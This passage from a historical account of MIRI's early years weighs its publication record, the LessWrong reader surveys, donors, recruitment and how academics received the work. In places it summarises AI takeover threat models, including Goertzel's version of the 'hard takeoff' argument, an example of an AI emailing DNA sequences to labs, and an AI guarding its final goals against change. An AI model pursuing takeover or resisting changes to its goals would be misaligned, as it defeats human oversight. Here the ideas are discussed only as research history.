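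Alexander explained that research differently, saying that no journal existed for it. The staff could only send journals the parts that touched on other fields, and they sometimes did. The ten articles suggest that journals were more open to the work than he implied. They appeared in nine journals and magazines, and several deal directly with the arrival of advanced AI or its risks. But his explanation does fit some of the work, such as the technical reports of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI's *Archived Papers* says that some papers were "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" for a journal. They include a long study of how to copy a human brain in software. Most of FHI's other papers did go to outside publishers.

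Alexander did not think this excuse covered mathematics. If MIRI wanted to produce real mathematical results, he wrote, it should share them with mathematicians.

Robby attributed this to a shortage of people. Louie Helm had left, and Soares and Fallenstein were new and needed training. Yudkowsky was slow at formal writing, and Robby believed that a mathematics professor was tutoring him in it. Paul Christiano was preparing a publishable version of the work on truth and probability, a very large job. MIRI wanted to hire a science writer to turn results into papers so that researchers could spend less time explaining them. Muehlhauser had complained of much the same shortage in 2011, and three years was a long time to leave it unfixed, even on a budget of about $1 million a year.

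Alexander was also sympathetic to Alyssa Vance's view that academics put publishing papers ahead of making progress. He was studying a psychiatric questionnaire at the time and estimated that the study itself would take about two hours, but the approvals and paperwork had already taken weeks. Much of that delay came from ethics review for medical research, which is not required for a mathematical proof.

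Ilya Shpitser, commenting on Alexander's post, took a position between the two. He thought counting papers was silly because it rewards people for splitting their work into the smallest pieces a journal will accept. But he said that a result in mathematics is not really finished until someone writes it up for referees, because serious problems often come to light in the writing. This is a better reason to worry about the 45 self-published works than their number, since a report that was never prepared for publication may contain a gap its author would otherwise have found.

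They also disagreed about who counted as working with MIRI. Alexander listed four research advisers with doctorates from good universities. The critic replied that working with someone means publishing a result with them. By that test, only Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, qualifies. He co-wrote two of the journal articles and a chapter. The other three do not appear as authors on MIRI's list for these years.

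The critic also noted that other researchers seldom cited the papers, but thought that Muehlhauser might well be putting things right, since most of MIRI's successes were recent. The table supports this timing, as 25 of the 39 works that count as refereed on the loose definition date from 2012 or later. Still, the critic did not want to give money to an organisation just because it seemed to be improving.

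### Papers per person

The critic said that most physics PhD graduates publish as many papers as MIRI had, in about half the time. Alexander took this to mean that one good student can produce a couple of solid papers a year, and that MIRI fell short by roughly a factor of ten.

Even on the loose definition, MIRI's 31 works by October 2014 average only about two a year since 2000. But the rate rose sharply. The institute published three chapters in its first eight years and 18 refereed works from 2012 to 2014, or six a year.

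Physics students are still a poor standard for an individual researcher at MIRI. A student usually joins a group with a research programme and a supervisor who knows which problems will lead to a paper and which journals will take it. Physicists also often share authorship, so one paper can appear on several people's records. MIRI's researchers had to choose their problems with little earlier work to build on, and few had published before. The comparison is fairer for the organisation as a whole, because donors spent more than a decade funding an institute that said it did research, and they could reasonably expect it to publish more than one student does.

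In a later online discussion, someone roughly compared MIRI with computer scientists in Norway, who published about 0.5 to 1 paper per person each year, and thought MIRI was about level with them in refereed technical work. The discussion was mostly about 2016 and 2017, so it is little help in judging the early years. For 2014, Alexander's post lists 14 employees and associates with "research" in their titles. At the Norwegian rate, they would have published 7 to 14 papers that year.

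MIRI's list has eight refereed works for 2014 on the loose definition, or 0.57 per person, which is near the bottom of the range. On the strict definition it has six, or 0.43 per person. Only two of these works, a conference paper and a workshop paper, were mathematical, which makes 0.14 per person. MIRI therefore came close to the Norwegian rate in 2014 only if its papers on forecasting, policy and philosophy are counted. Some of the 14 people were associates who may have spent little time on MIRI's work, which makes the rate look too low, but it is also inflated by several papers that outsiders such as Bostrom co-wrote.

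Computer scientists are a better comparison than physicists for MIRI after 2013, because they also publish at conferences and work in small groups. For MIRI's earlier years, FHI is a better comparison, because it was also small and faced the same lack of specialist journals. Muehlhauser had admitted that FHI published more than MIRI. Even while defending MIRI in 2014, Alexander recommended FHI to donors who cared about papers and prestige. FHI showed that work on AI risk could get past referees in these years, but some of the gap arose because its researchers had much more to gain from publishing.

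## Who read the reports and blogs

In 2011 Yudkowsky said two audiences mattered to the Singularity Institute, the general public and competent AGI researchers, and he thought it could reach both without philosophy journals. The public is easier to study because the blogger Scott Alexander surveyed LessWrong's readers five times between 2009 and 2014. For donors and researchers there are only scattered accounts, some second-hand.

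### The LessWrong surveys

Alexander announced the surveys in posts on LessWrong and invited every reader to take part, including those who didn't comment on the site. Members upvoted people who said they had filled one in, and one newcomer admitted to opening an account partly to get the votes.

The 2009 LessWrong survey had 166 respondents, with an average age of 27. There was no survey in 2010, and the next four were much larger.

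| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 |
| Days open | 33 | 23 | 40 | 27 |
| Average age | 27.2 | 27.8 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Work or study in computing, including AI | 38% | 38% | 40% | 42% |
| Number in AI | 43 | 39 | 47 | 42 |
| Number teaching in academia | 48 | 54 | 77 | 86 |
| Number with a PhD | 65 | 71 | 90 | 105 |
| **How they found the site** | | | | |
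| Followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |
| Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story | 18% | 22% | 24% | 26% |
| Link from another site | 24% | 24% | 23% | 31% |
| Friend | 11% | 12% | 15% | 13% |
| **Likeliest cause of a global catastrophe** | | | | |
| Engineered pandemic | 18% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| Unfriendly AI | 17% | 14% | 14% | 16% |

The typical respondent was a man in his twenties who was a student or wrote software. About 40% were students. In 2014, 28% had no degree, 37% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and 7% had a PhD.

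The number of respondents grew by half between 2011 and 2013, but the number in AI hardly changed. Some of those in AI were probably students, since most students gave a field when Alexander asked for their profession. Forty people is a tiny share of the readership, but an institute that hired only a few researchers could have hired most of them from a group that size. More than 100 mathematicians also answered each of the last three surveys, and they became more useful to MIRI after it turned to mathematics in 2013.

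Readers did not simply adopt Yudkowsky's priorities. Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, and engineered pandemics were the most common answer in all four of the larger surveys. The 2012 result surprised one reader so much that he wondered whether the site was discussing the wrong risks. But someone who thinks a pandemic is more likely can still want to fund AI research, for example because fewer people are working on it. In 2014, respondents rated MIRI's mission 3.9 out of 5 on average and its effectiveness 3.2.

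Readers' median guess for the year of the Singularity also moved later, from 2067 in 2009 to 2080 in 2011 and 2090 in 2014. This doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the readership kept changing. Only about 40% of the people who answered in 2013 had taken an earlier survey.

Readers also spent less time on the site. The median respondent reported 15 minutes a day in 2011, 10 in 2012 and 2013, and 5 in 2014. About a quarter said they had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, the long argument that Yudkowsky had spent two years writing. Some had never heard of it.

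### People the surveys missed

Alexander doubted that the survey reached the whole community. In 2012, some of his friends who were closely involved in the community had not heard of the survey until he told them. Vladimir Nesov had counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments each, but only about 620 of that year's respondents had ever commented or posted. The survey therefore covered at most 45% of the people who had been active on the site, though some of the others had probably left by then. It is not known what share of the readers who never commented or posted took part.

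Respondents chose to take part, and keen readers are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire. People who thought AI risk was silly may have stopped visiting before they saw one. The average rating for MIRI's mission therefore comes mostly from people who had stayed, and is weak evidence of how newcomers reacted to the site's arguments.

The surveys also cannot measure what share of a profession the site reached. If 1,000 AI researchers had each read one of Yudkowsky's posts in 2010 and never returned, Alexander's results would have looked the same as if none of them had heard of LessWrong.

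### The fan fiction

Yudkowsky began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry tests magic by experiment, in February 2010 and published it online in instalments until March 2015. By 2013 the story was the most common answer when Alexander asked readers how they had found the site. In 2014 about 60% of respondents had read all the instalments published by then, twice as many as had read all or nearly all of the Sequences.

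The fan fiction was good at attracting readers, although Su3su2u1 had mocked MIRI as a producer of fan fiction and blog posts. Hardly any readers came through universities. In 2011 and 2013, only one survey respondent in each year had found LessWrong through a school course. In both years, more readers came from *Common Sense Atheism*, which Muehlhauser had written before he joined the institute, than from any other blog.

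Someone who arrived through the story still had to become interested in AI, and most respondents gave nothing to MIRI. The referral figures count readers, so they do not show how much money the story brought in.

### From reader to Visiting Fellow

The Visiting Fellows programme was the clearest route from the blog to the institute. After the first 15 readers had spent the summer of 2009 in Santa Clara, Salamon invited more to come at any time of year. In her next call, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), she asked applicants to email her a résumé and a few other details, and told those who were unsure to "err on the side of sending in an application". Fellows could stay for as little as a week.

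One fellow described the route on the blog xuenay. While a graduate student in physics, the fellow began posting questions on LessWrong, such as how to raise rational children, and became one of its more highly rated authors. Salamon then proposed a meetup while she was passing through Santa Barbara. The next day she argued that because billions of people could die, someone with a 0.1% chance of preventing those deaths would do as much good, on average, as someone certain to save millions. The fellow asked the physics department for leave, moved to Santa Clara to help with the programme for the summer, and stayed on.

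The blog made that meeting possible, but a conversation persuaded the student to move. An 18-year-old who replied to Salamon had also read many essays and watched many videos without realising that anyone was "actually working on these problems". He had left high school and wanted to know which skills would make him useful.

One visiting fellow decided to build a successful career in a field he enjoyed, rather than do research, and to donate some of his earnings to reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). He valued having met people he knew from LessWrong, including Kaj Sotala, who later wrote several of the institute's refereed papers. Muehlhauser also first came to the institute as a visiting fellow. So the blog probably contributed more to the institute's academic output than a list of publications would suggest, because it helped bring in people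 who could write papers.

In February 2011 the staff told GiveWell that the fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, mostly to house and feed the fellows. That is $180,000 a year, more than a third of the institute's spending. The staff listed "evangelism" among their activities, by which they meant interesting more people and preparing for a future Friendly AI team. That summer they tried a ten-week "Rationality Boot Camp" instead of the fellows programme. Jasen Murray, who had been running the fellows programme, resigned at the end of the camp, according to Muehlhauser.

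### Where the money came from

In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous donor said their decision to give had depended heavily on LessWrong. Discussions there had persuaded the donor that Friendly AI was more urgent than the causes they had cared about before. The donor did look at MIRI's papers, but had already decided by then, and the reading was "largely sanity-checking". This account may not be typical, because MIRI was asking its donors why 2013 had been by far its best year for fundraising and chose which answer to publish.

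In his surveys, Alexander asked respondents how much they had given in a year to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality combined.

| Survey | People who answered | Average gift | Implied total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 961 | $309 | $297,000 |
| 2013 | 1,191 | $307 | $366,000 |
| 2014 | 1,011 | $512 | $517,000 |

These sums are large next to MIRI's budget of about $1 million a year, but very few readers provided them. At least three-quarters of the people who answered had given nothing. In 2013 the standard deviation of the gifts, a measure of how widely they varied, was $4,205. This implies that a dollar picked at random from the total came, on average, from someone who had given about $58,000.

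Nearly 90% of the 2013 money came from people who identified as effective altruists, meaning that they tried to use evidence to do as much good as they could. The 412 effective altruists who answered gave $800 each on average, and the other 853 respondents gave $53.

Nobody checked these answers, and one false claim of $100,000 would make up more than a quarter of the 2013 total. Some respondents gave absurd answers to other questions, such as a Singularity date that filled the answer box with nines. If the donation figures are roughly right, LessWrong's value to MIRI as a source of donations depended on at most a few dozen people. A much smaller website could have raised nearly as much if those people had read it.

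The institute also used the blog to ask for money. *MIRI's 2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013), posted on LessWrong, announced that several major donors would match other gifts dollar for dollar, up to $200,000. The matching makes it harder to say which money came through the blog, because it gave readers a reason to donate, and the large donors may have given more because of the readers.

Peter Thiel started donating to the institute before the blogs existed. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his first matching challenge, for $100,000, to the winter of 2005–2006, most of a year before Overcoming Bias opened. Yudkowsky's treatises were already online, but Thiel may have learned about the institute from people he knew. In 2014, *Tumblr on MIRI* ranked Thiel as the institute's largest donor and Jaan Tallinn as its third largest, but didn't mention what either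 had read. Tallinn had told Karnofsky in 2011 that he knew little about the institute's research, so its papers probably weren't what attracted him.

The blogs also reached people who decided not to give. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) was written by someone who knew about the issue only from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and talking to the institute's president, Michael Vassar. GiveWell's followers had asked several times for its opinion of the institute. GiveWell could have sent the institute many donors, but in 2012 Karnofsky advised people not to donate.

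Su3su2u1 did not think rich supporters proved much, and cited BlackLight Power, a company that claimed it could get energy by burning water. It had raised nearly $100 million over two decades, with several big names in energy production behind it. Alexander agreed that people outside a field often can't judge such claims, but said he had more confidence in MIRI because some AI researchers were willing to vouch for it.

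### Researchers

Alexander describes Shane Legg as the institute's most influential contact in the AI industry. Legg co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought for about $400 million, and helped persuade Google to set up an ethics board for AI. Legg wrote that a grant from the institute paid for some of his early work, and he once called the institute "the best hope that we have". The institute helped him, but its writing may not have been what drew him in. He had worked with Ben Goertzel at Webmind around 2000, so he could have heard of Yudkowsky's ideas from a colleague.

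Paul Christiano was writing on LessWrong by December 2010, when he posted an idea for using cryptography to confine an unfriendly AI. He took part in the institute's first mathematics workshop in 2012. His 2010 post doesn't show what first interested him in AI risk.

By 2014 MIRI had assembled a small group of people with mathematical ability. Besides Christiano, Alexander listed two people with doctorates in mathematics, one with a doctorate in computer science, and someone who had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a perfect score. He thought this was good for an organisation that competed with Google for the same people and offered about half the pay. He did not say how they had come to MIRI.

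Alexander also said that MIRI had influenced many people in Google's AI department. Su3su2u1 disagreed, and Alexander wrote that this part of their argument turned into "Dueling Anecdotal Evidence". Su3su2u1, a physicist working in machine learning, had read some of the institute's technical documents on its website and was unimpressed. This counts against the documents, because Su3su2u1 had the background to judge them.

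### Readers who came through papers

In 2012, Muehlhauser said that Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny had come to the subject through Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. Beckstead was a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers who later worked at FHI, and Matheny went on to direct the research agency of the US intelligence services.

*Astronomical Waste* appeared in *Utilitas*, a refereed philosophy journal, in 2003. Bostrom also put it on his website, so it is not clear whether Beckstead and Matheny needed the journal to find it or to take it seriously. Beckstead may have come to the subject through both refereed and self-published work, since he could well be the unnamed Rutgers student who cited *Creating Friendly AI* as an inspiration for his dissertation.

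Some people were reluctant to read papers posted online as PDFs. In the 2012 discussion, one reader said that having to open a PDF was nearly as bad as having to pay. Another said they would normally close a PDF immediately unless they really needed it. Muehlhauser replied that most people didn't mind PDFs and that some, including him, preferred them. He had looked into producing web versions of the institute's papers and decided they weren't yet worth the cost. The format probably mattered little to academics, who read PDFs all the time, and more to the casual readers a blog attracts.

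Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached far more people than any of these papers. Oxford University Press published it in 2014, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. Alexander counted the book as partly MIRI's achievement because it drew on MIRI's ideas. He also mentioned supportive comments from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Su3su2u1 asked how many of MIRI's famous supporters had published anything in computer science or pure mathematics.

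### What another channel would have done

The blogs have a better record than the papers of bringing in small donors and volunteers, while the papers may have helped attract academics like Beckstead. It is less clear which channel brought in the largest donors. But these successes are poor evidence about which channel worked best, partly because by 2011 the institute had published hundreds of blog posts and no journal articles.

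Suppose 1,000 people read the blog and 10 of them start working on AI risk, while 50 people read a journal article and 2 of them do. The blog has produced five times as many recruits, but each reader of the article was four times as likely to become one. The institute might then have done better to write more articles, or the next 50 readers might have been less interested than the first, but nobody counted readers well enough to tell.

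Most of the accounts also come from people who joined or gave money. Muehlhauser asked people who already worked on threats to human survival what had influenced them, and MIRI asked its donors. An AI researcher who closed *Creating Friendly AI* after two pages in 2001 would have been in neither group. That researcher might have read a short journal article or, as Alyssa Vance suspected, might have ignored the subject in any form.

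Even the people involved could not always say what had caused a particular outcome. A donor might discover the problem on LessWrong, become convinced after talking to someone at a meetup, and check a paper before sending money. Without the paper, the donor might have given anyway or decided that the institute wasn't serious. Alexander admitted that he was giving MIRI credit for events it may not have caused, since Legg, Tallinn and Thiel might have pushed for the same ethics board at Google even if they had never heard of MIRI.

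## How academics cited and received the work

In the argument that Scott Alexander collected in *Tumblr on MIRI*, the critic su3su2u1 said the purpose of MIRI's outreach was to get AI researchers working on its ideas. Anyone could check whether this had happened by looking at who cited MIRI's papers. By 2014 MIRI's supporters could point to encouraging remarks from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and other famous people, but su3su2u1 did not think these showed that the outreach had worked.

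### What citations measure

Alexander at first took this for an argument about prestige, in which papers earn citations, which bring status, which makes people listen. Su3su2u1 replied that citations matter because they show which researchers are already using an idea. A celebrity's newspaper article could at best lead researchers to use an idea, and su3su2u1 saw no reason to measure publicity when that use was easy to measure directly. Su3su2u1 thought MIRI had done badly by this standard. Su3su2u1, who had left physics after graduate school, claimed that one paper from those years had more citations than everything MIRI had ever published in peer-reviewed journals, and that most of MIRI's citations came from an "echo chamber" of MIRI and FHI citing each other.

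Alexander replied that small specialities always look closed. He was studying a psychiatric questionnaire, and the three or four research teams that worked on it mostly cited one another, with occasional interest from elsewhere in psychiatry. Among the citations in MIRI's case, he kept finding Marcus Hutter, Roman Yampolskiy and Ben Goertzel as well as Bostrom, so he thought the circle had four or five members instead of two. He also argued that researchers cite only what bears on their own work, so Stuart Russell, writing a paper on the details of a learning algorithm, would have no reason to cite an estimate of when superintelligence will arrive.

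This explains the low count, but a new field can have the same citation record as a group of friends who never face a hostile reader. The teams studying the questionnaire could also test a rival's results on patients, while MIRI and FHI had no such test for a forecast about superintelligence. Citations from outside their circle are therefore more informative than the total, especially when it is clear how the citing author used the work.

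In April 2011, a commenter on *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* noted that, according to Google Scholar, both of Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapters already had more citations than his introduction to Bayesian reasoning, which had been on his website since 2003. This may be because academics find a book chapter easier to cite than a web page, or because the introduction is a tutorial, which people often learn from without citing. Google Scholar also counts theses, reports and preprints, so its totals don't separate citations by outside researchers from those by colleagues.

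### Five works that cited Yudkowsky

In 2014, neither side of the dispute listed the works that cited MIRI. The table lists five works published before 2015 that cited at least one of Yudkowsky's main texts on AI: *Creating Friendly AI*, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) and his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk.

| Citing work | Text cited | Where the author worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russell and Norvig's textbook, third edition (2009) | 2008 chapter | Mainstream AI |
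| David Chalmers's paper on the singularity (2010) | CEV | Philosophy |
| A Rutgers dissertation, probably from 2011 | *Creating Friendly AI* | Philosophy |
| The institute's chapter on machine ethics (2012) | *Creating Friendly AI*, 2008 chapter | Singularity Institute |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) | CEV, 2008 chapter | FHI |

The table lists known cases, some of them from readers' accounts, and is not a sample from Google Scholar or any other index. It shows that people outside the circle cited Yudkowsky, but not how often. A full count would probably look worse for him, because a citation in a famous textbook is easier to remember than ten in colleagues' reports. The table also includes no machine ethicist from outside the institute. Muehlhauser complained in 2011 that machine ethics had not caught up with Yudkowsky, but only a search of the field's journals could show whether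 it had ignored him.

### The standard AI textbook

The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Russell, of Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, came out in December 2009. It has three pages on the proposition that success in AI might mean the end of the human race. It cites Yudkowsky's chapter, then about a year old, for the view that designers should build friendliness in from the start, but should also expect their designs to have flaws and the machine to change as it learns.

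Students who had never heard of LessWrong could now learn about Friendly AI from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Alexander thought parts of the passage came straight from MIRI's arguments. Su3su2u1 was unimpressed, saying that Russell and Norvig had only acknowledged that MIRI existed, and that if someone like Russell wanted to help, he should publish a good technical result with Yudkowsky. A textbook surveys what people have proposed, so a mention in one is weak evidence that any researcher has built on the idea.

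Russell's interest went beyond the citation. By October 2014 his website linked to MIRI and he was due to attend its next workshop. In MIRI's 2014 plan, quoted in *Tumblr on MIRI*, Muehlhauser reported that AI researchers had begun to ask what the technical research agenda was and what their students could do about it. He partly credited Russell's conversations at AI conferences. Muehlhauser wanted donors to believe this, but if he was right, some researchers were paying attention before MIRI had published much for them to cite.

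Other praise also never appeared in citations. Moshe Looks, described as Google's lead AGI developer, told a conference in Oxford that AI developers "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says", even if it was annoying to admit he was right. Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed the remark in 2011. Looks was one of MIRI's research advisers by 2014, so he was not a neutral judge of the work.

### Chalmers and his commentators

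David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, had first encountered the idea of an intelligence explosion as a student. He wrote in a footnote that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit had spurred him to think about it further. This led to *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, a paper of nearly 60 pages published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010.

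Chalmers argued that people will create human-level AI before long, since the brain is a machine that they should eventually be able to imitate. If they can extend the method they used, they or their machines will then create something more intelligent than any human, which he called AI+. An intelligence explosion could follow. He expected this within centuries unless something prevented it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines.

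Chalmers, a leading philosopher, then drew on Yudkowsky's work when he asked how people could make the outcome a good one. A LessWrong summary, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, gives his two main options. If the first AI+ comes from copying human brains, it will start with something like human values. Otherwise, programmers might put friendly values in directly. For this second option, the summary cites a 2004 work by Yudkowsky, who self-published the essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that year.

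The journal followed with a symposium on the paper. In his reply, *The singularity* (Chalmers 2012), Chalmers thanked his commentators for 26 contributions, some of which discussed his article in detail while others developed their own ideas. One contributor, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, took up the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that people could not understand a lion even if it could talk, because understanding depends on a shared way of life. Shanahan (2012) asked how much harder an AI+ would be to understand. In a footnote, he credited the idea of AI+ to the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the novelist Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Chalmers, but not to Yudkowsky. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, who was sceptical about the whole argument, summarised Chalmers's version in two premises before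 replying to it. Neither premise mentions the design of an AI's goals.

Su3su2u1's measure is misleading here because the institute's conference prompted Chalmers's paper, but a conference invitation doesn't count as a citation. Other academics could then cite Chalmers when discussing the subject, so the institute lost citations because its outreach had worked. This is only a partial excuse, because Good and Vinge had described an intelligence explosion long before the institute existed, and Shanahan was right to credit them. Yudkowsky's contribution was mostly about goals, so commentators discussing how to give an AI good values had less reason to leave him out.

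### The dissertation at Rutgers

The Rutgers student who had named *Creating Friendly AI* as an inspiration was probably Evan Williams. The reader who reported the dissertation in April 2011 did not name the student, but said the subject was what to do when unsure which moral view is correct. The student's answer involved strategies that help with a wide range of goals, including those people would have if their judgement were better. Rutgers lists two philosophy dissertations from about that time whose titles fit. Williams completed "Ethics Under Moral Neutrality" under Larry Temkin in 2011, and Andrew Sepielli completed his, on "practical rationality and normative uncertainty", in 2010.

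Sepielli's work fits less well. He argued that a person who is unsure what is right should choose the action with the highest expected value, weighing how good or bad it would be under each moral view by how likely that view is to be true. The reader instead described actions that make sense before the moral question is settled. For example, a student who can't decide whether morality is about making people happy or treating them fairly can still learn more about the world, stay healthy and save money, because these would help with either. Nick Beckstead, another of Temkin's students, is also a weaker candidate, since he did not finish until 2013 and wrote about the importance of the far future.

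Yudkowsky's treatise is relevant to the dissertation because he wanted an AI to treat its goals as hypotheses that might be wrong, which is much like the position of a person who is unsure about morality. The reader said the student discussed the treatise at greater length than the other two inspirations, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. This is better evidence of influence than a citation in a list of works on AI risk, because the student had no need to mention AI. However, it is only one dissertation, and few people read dissertations.

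### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book used more of Yudkowsky's work than any of the others did. As an example of how an AI might take over, Bostrom gave the scenario from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in which the AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories. Later he examined CEV as a serious proposal for choosing an AI's goals, discussed its difficulties, and compared it with alternatives such as telling the AI to do whatever is morally right.

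By su3su2u1's standard, these citations would count for little, because Bostrom led FHI and had advised the institute. But Bostrom's book brought the ideas to people outside that circle. *Tumblr on MIRI* says the *Financial Times*, the *Economist* and the *Guardian* all gave it good reviews. Academics who wanted to argue with the ideas could now cite a book from Oxford University Press, and many cited it instead of Yudkowsky.

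### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who had endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and edited Yudkowsky's chapter on general intelligence, wrote one of the most detailed criticisms. He had held the title of director of research at the institute while it helped to pay for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, though he said he had never directed any other research there. After the institute dropped OpenCog, he gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. In October 2010 he wrote about OpenCog on his blog, and many people influenced by the institute commented. One wrote that anyone who went ahead with an AGI without being completely sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust".

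Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied to the claim behind these comments, which was that building an advanced AGI without a proof that it is safe will very probably end the human race. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found a clear argument for it. He promised to correct the essay if anyone sent him a link. In the meantime he put an argument together himself from things people at the institute often said:

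1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complicated and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift into something that has no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it will quite probably go through a "hard takeoff", in which it rapidly makes itself far more intelligent and nobody can stop it.
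4. Unless its designers had proved it Friendly, an AGI that did this would very probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first claim plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sympathy for other minds. He rejected the second because he thought human values were sturdy, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff could happen, but only after gradual progress to an AGI that was clearly as intelligent as a very intelligent human. He didn't know how likely a bad outcome would be after that, and he didn't think the institute knew either.

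Goertzel's main complaint was that the institute had shown that a disaster was possible and then treated it as likely. The difference matters because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If a hard takeoff has a 50% chance, and an AGI not proven safe then has a 50% chance of destroying humanity, the risk by this route is 25%. For a risk of 90%, each step would need a probability of about 95%. Even a 25% risk would justify a great deal of safety research, so his objection weakens the claim that AGI projects are bound to kill everyone much more than it weakens the case for the institute. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity and that its ethics were "a Very Important Problem".

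He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof holds only under its assumptions, and physicists might revise the ones about the physical world. Nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. He thought any AGI able to run on a realistic computer would be partly unpredictable. He also thought his own theoretical design, GOLEM, came closer to provable safety than anything the institute had made public, though it needed far too much computing power to build. He called CEV "a very science-fictional and incredibly infeasible idea".

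Goertzel proposed instead building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and developing a theory of their ethics by studying their behaviour. People could then decide whether to go further. This works only if an early AGI's behaviour reliably predicts a later one's. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard in 2003 that a badly trained AI would appear to work until it was powerful enough to do harm, and Goertzel did not directly answer that objection in his essay. But he was right that the institute expected people to give up their research because of an argument it had spread across hundreds of posts.

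Goertzel noted that Robin Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil knew the institute well and did not accept the Scary Idea either, though Bostrom's 2014 book was much gloomier than Goertzel's remark suggests. Paul Christiano, who worked with MIRI on its first mathematical result, wrote that he disagreed strongly with many of the views behind its activities. He thought a sudden jump to superhuman AI very unlikely, and he didn't think MIRI was much better prepared for the technical problems than mainstream AI researchers would be in future. The number of able people who worked with MIRI is therefore weak evidence of how many of them believed its arguments.

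The essay had an effect on LessWrong, where someone posted an extract as *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010). Within three days, a member had written a post called "What I would like the SIAI to publish". A chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon, dated 2012, finally set out the argument in order, with references.

### Pei Wang's objections

In April 2012 Muehlhauser tried to persuade Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University who edited the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. Wang was as close as anyone to the reader Yudkowsky had said he wanted. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang 2012) records their two weeks of messages. Muehlhauser began with the recommendation from his chapter with Salamon that people should speed up safety research and slow down research on making AI more capable.

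Wang thought this was wrong because he and the institute meant different things by AGI. He defined intelligence as adapting to the world without enough knowledge, time or computing power. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has unlimited computing power, so Wang did not consider it intelligent, and he thought conclusions about systems like it were mostly irrelevant to his own systems.

Wang argued that an AI that adapts will also change its goals. It starts with the goals its designers gave it and derives others from its beliefs, and the derived goals may become more important. Two copies of one design could end up with very different goals if they had different experiences. Wang concluded that making an AI moral would depend mainly on educating it, and that designers could not guarantee the result, just as parents cannot guarantee that a baby will never become a criminal. Wang also argued that nobody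 could work out how to educate an AGI before knowing how to build one, and that even an AI with perfect goals could do harm through ignorance when it met something new.

Muehlhauser's answer distinguished an AI's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from the goals it pursues as means to them. He agreed that the means would change with experience, but argued that an AI has a reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to finish *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes, people could not predict each move, but they could be fairly sure it would finish. He also named work that could be done without an AGI, such as finding out what humans want.

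Muehlhauser and Wang did not settle whether the systems people build will have final goals that they protect. Muehlhauser's argument depends on the AI being able to tell its final goals from its other goals and taking care to protect them. In Wang's design, goals compete and none is protected. If AGIs turn out like Wang's, a careful specification of human values would not last, and much of the institute's research would be of little use. Such AGIs might also be more dangerous. One LessWrong reader wrote that people are bad at raising children, who often grow up to be awful. The reader argued that if safety depends on education, that is a reason not to spend money on Friendly AI, but it is not a reason to build an AGI. Another replied that most children turn out average. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

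Wang also said that Yudkowsky's approach had "several serious conceptual and theoretical problems" and that most AGI researchers did not accept it but "have not bothered to criticize it". He gave no survey or examples, and Looks and Shane Legg had not ignored the work, but Wang was well placed to know how his colleagues had received it. The neglect he described was worse for the institute than hostile criticism, which would at least have explained what was wrong.

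The dialogue gives some idea of why busy experts did not engage. When Muehlhauser referred Wang to Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Wang said he couldn't access it, although Bostrom had put it on his website. Muehlhauser offered to email it. Wang had no time to review the institute's chapter on machine ethics in detail. Some LessWrong readers found Muehlhauser's messages off-putting, and one said the jargon and the links to posts explaining it were alienating and might seem condescending. Wang ended the exchange by suggesting that both sides analyse their beliefs "in proper forms of publication at a future time".

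Bill Hibbard, who had been arguing with Yudkowsky since 2003, responded more warmly that month and found more common ground with Muehlhauser in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). Hibbard praised one of the institute's papers but thought it too pessimistic about whether machines could learn human values, which was also his old disagreement with Yudkowsky.

### Researchers who dismissed the subject

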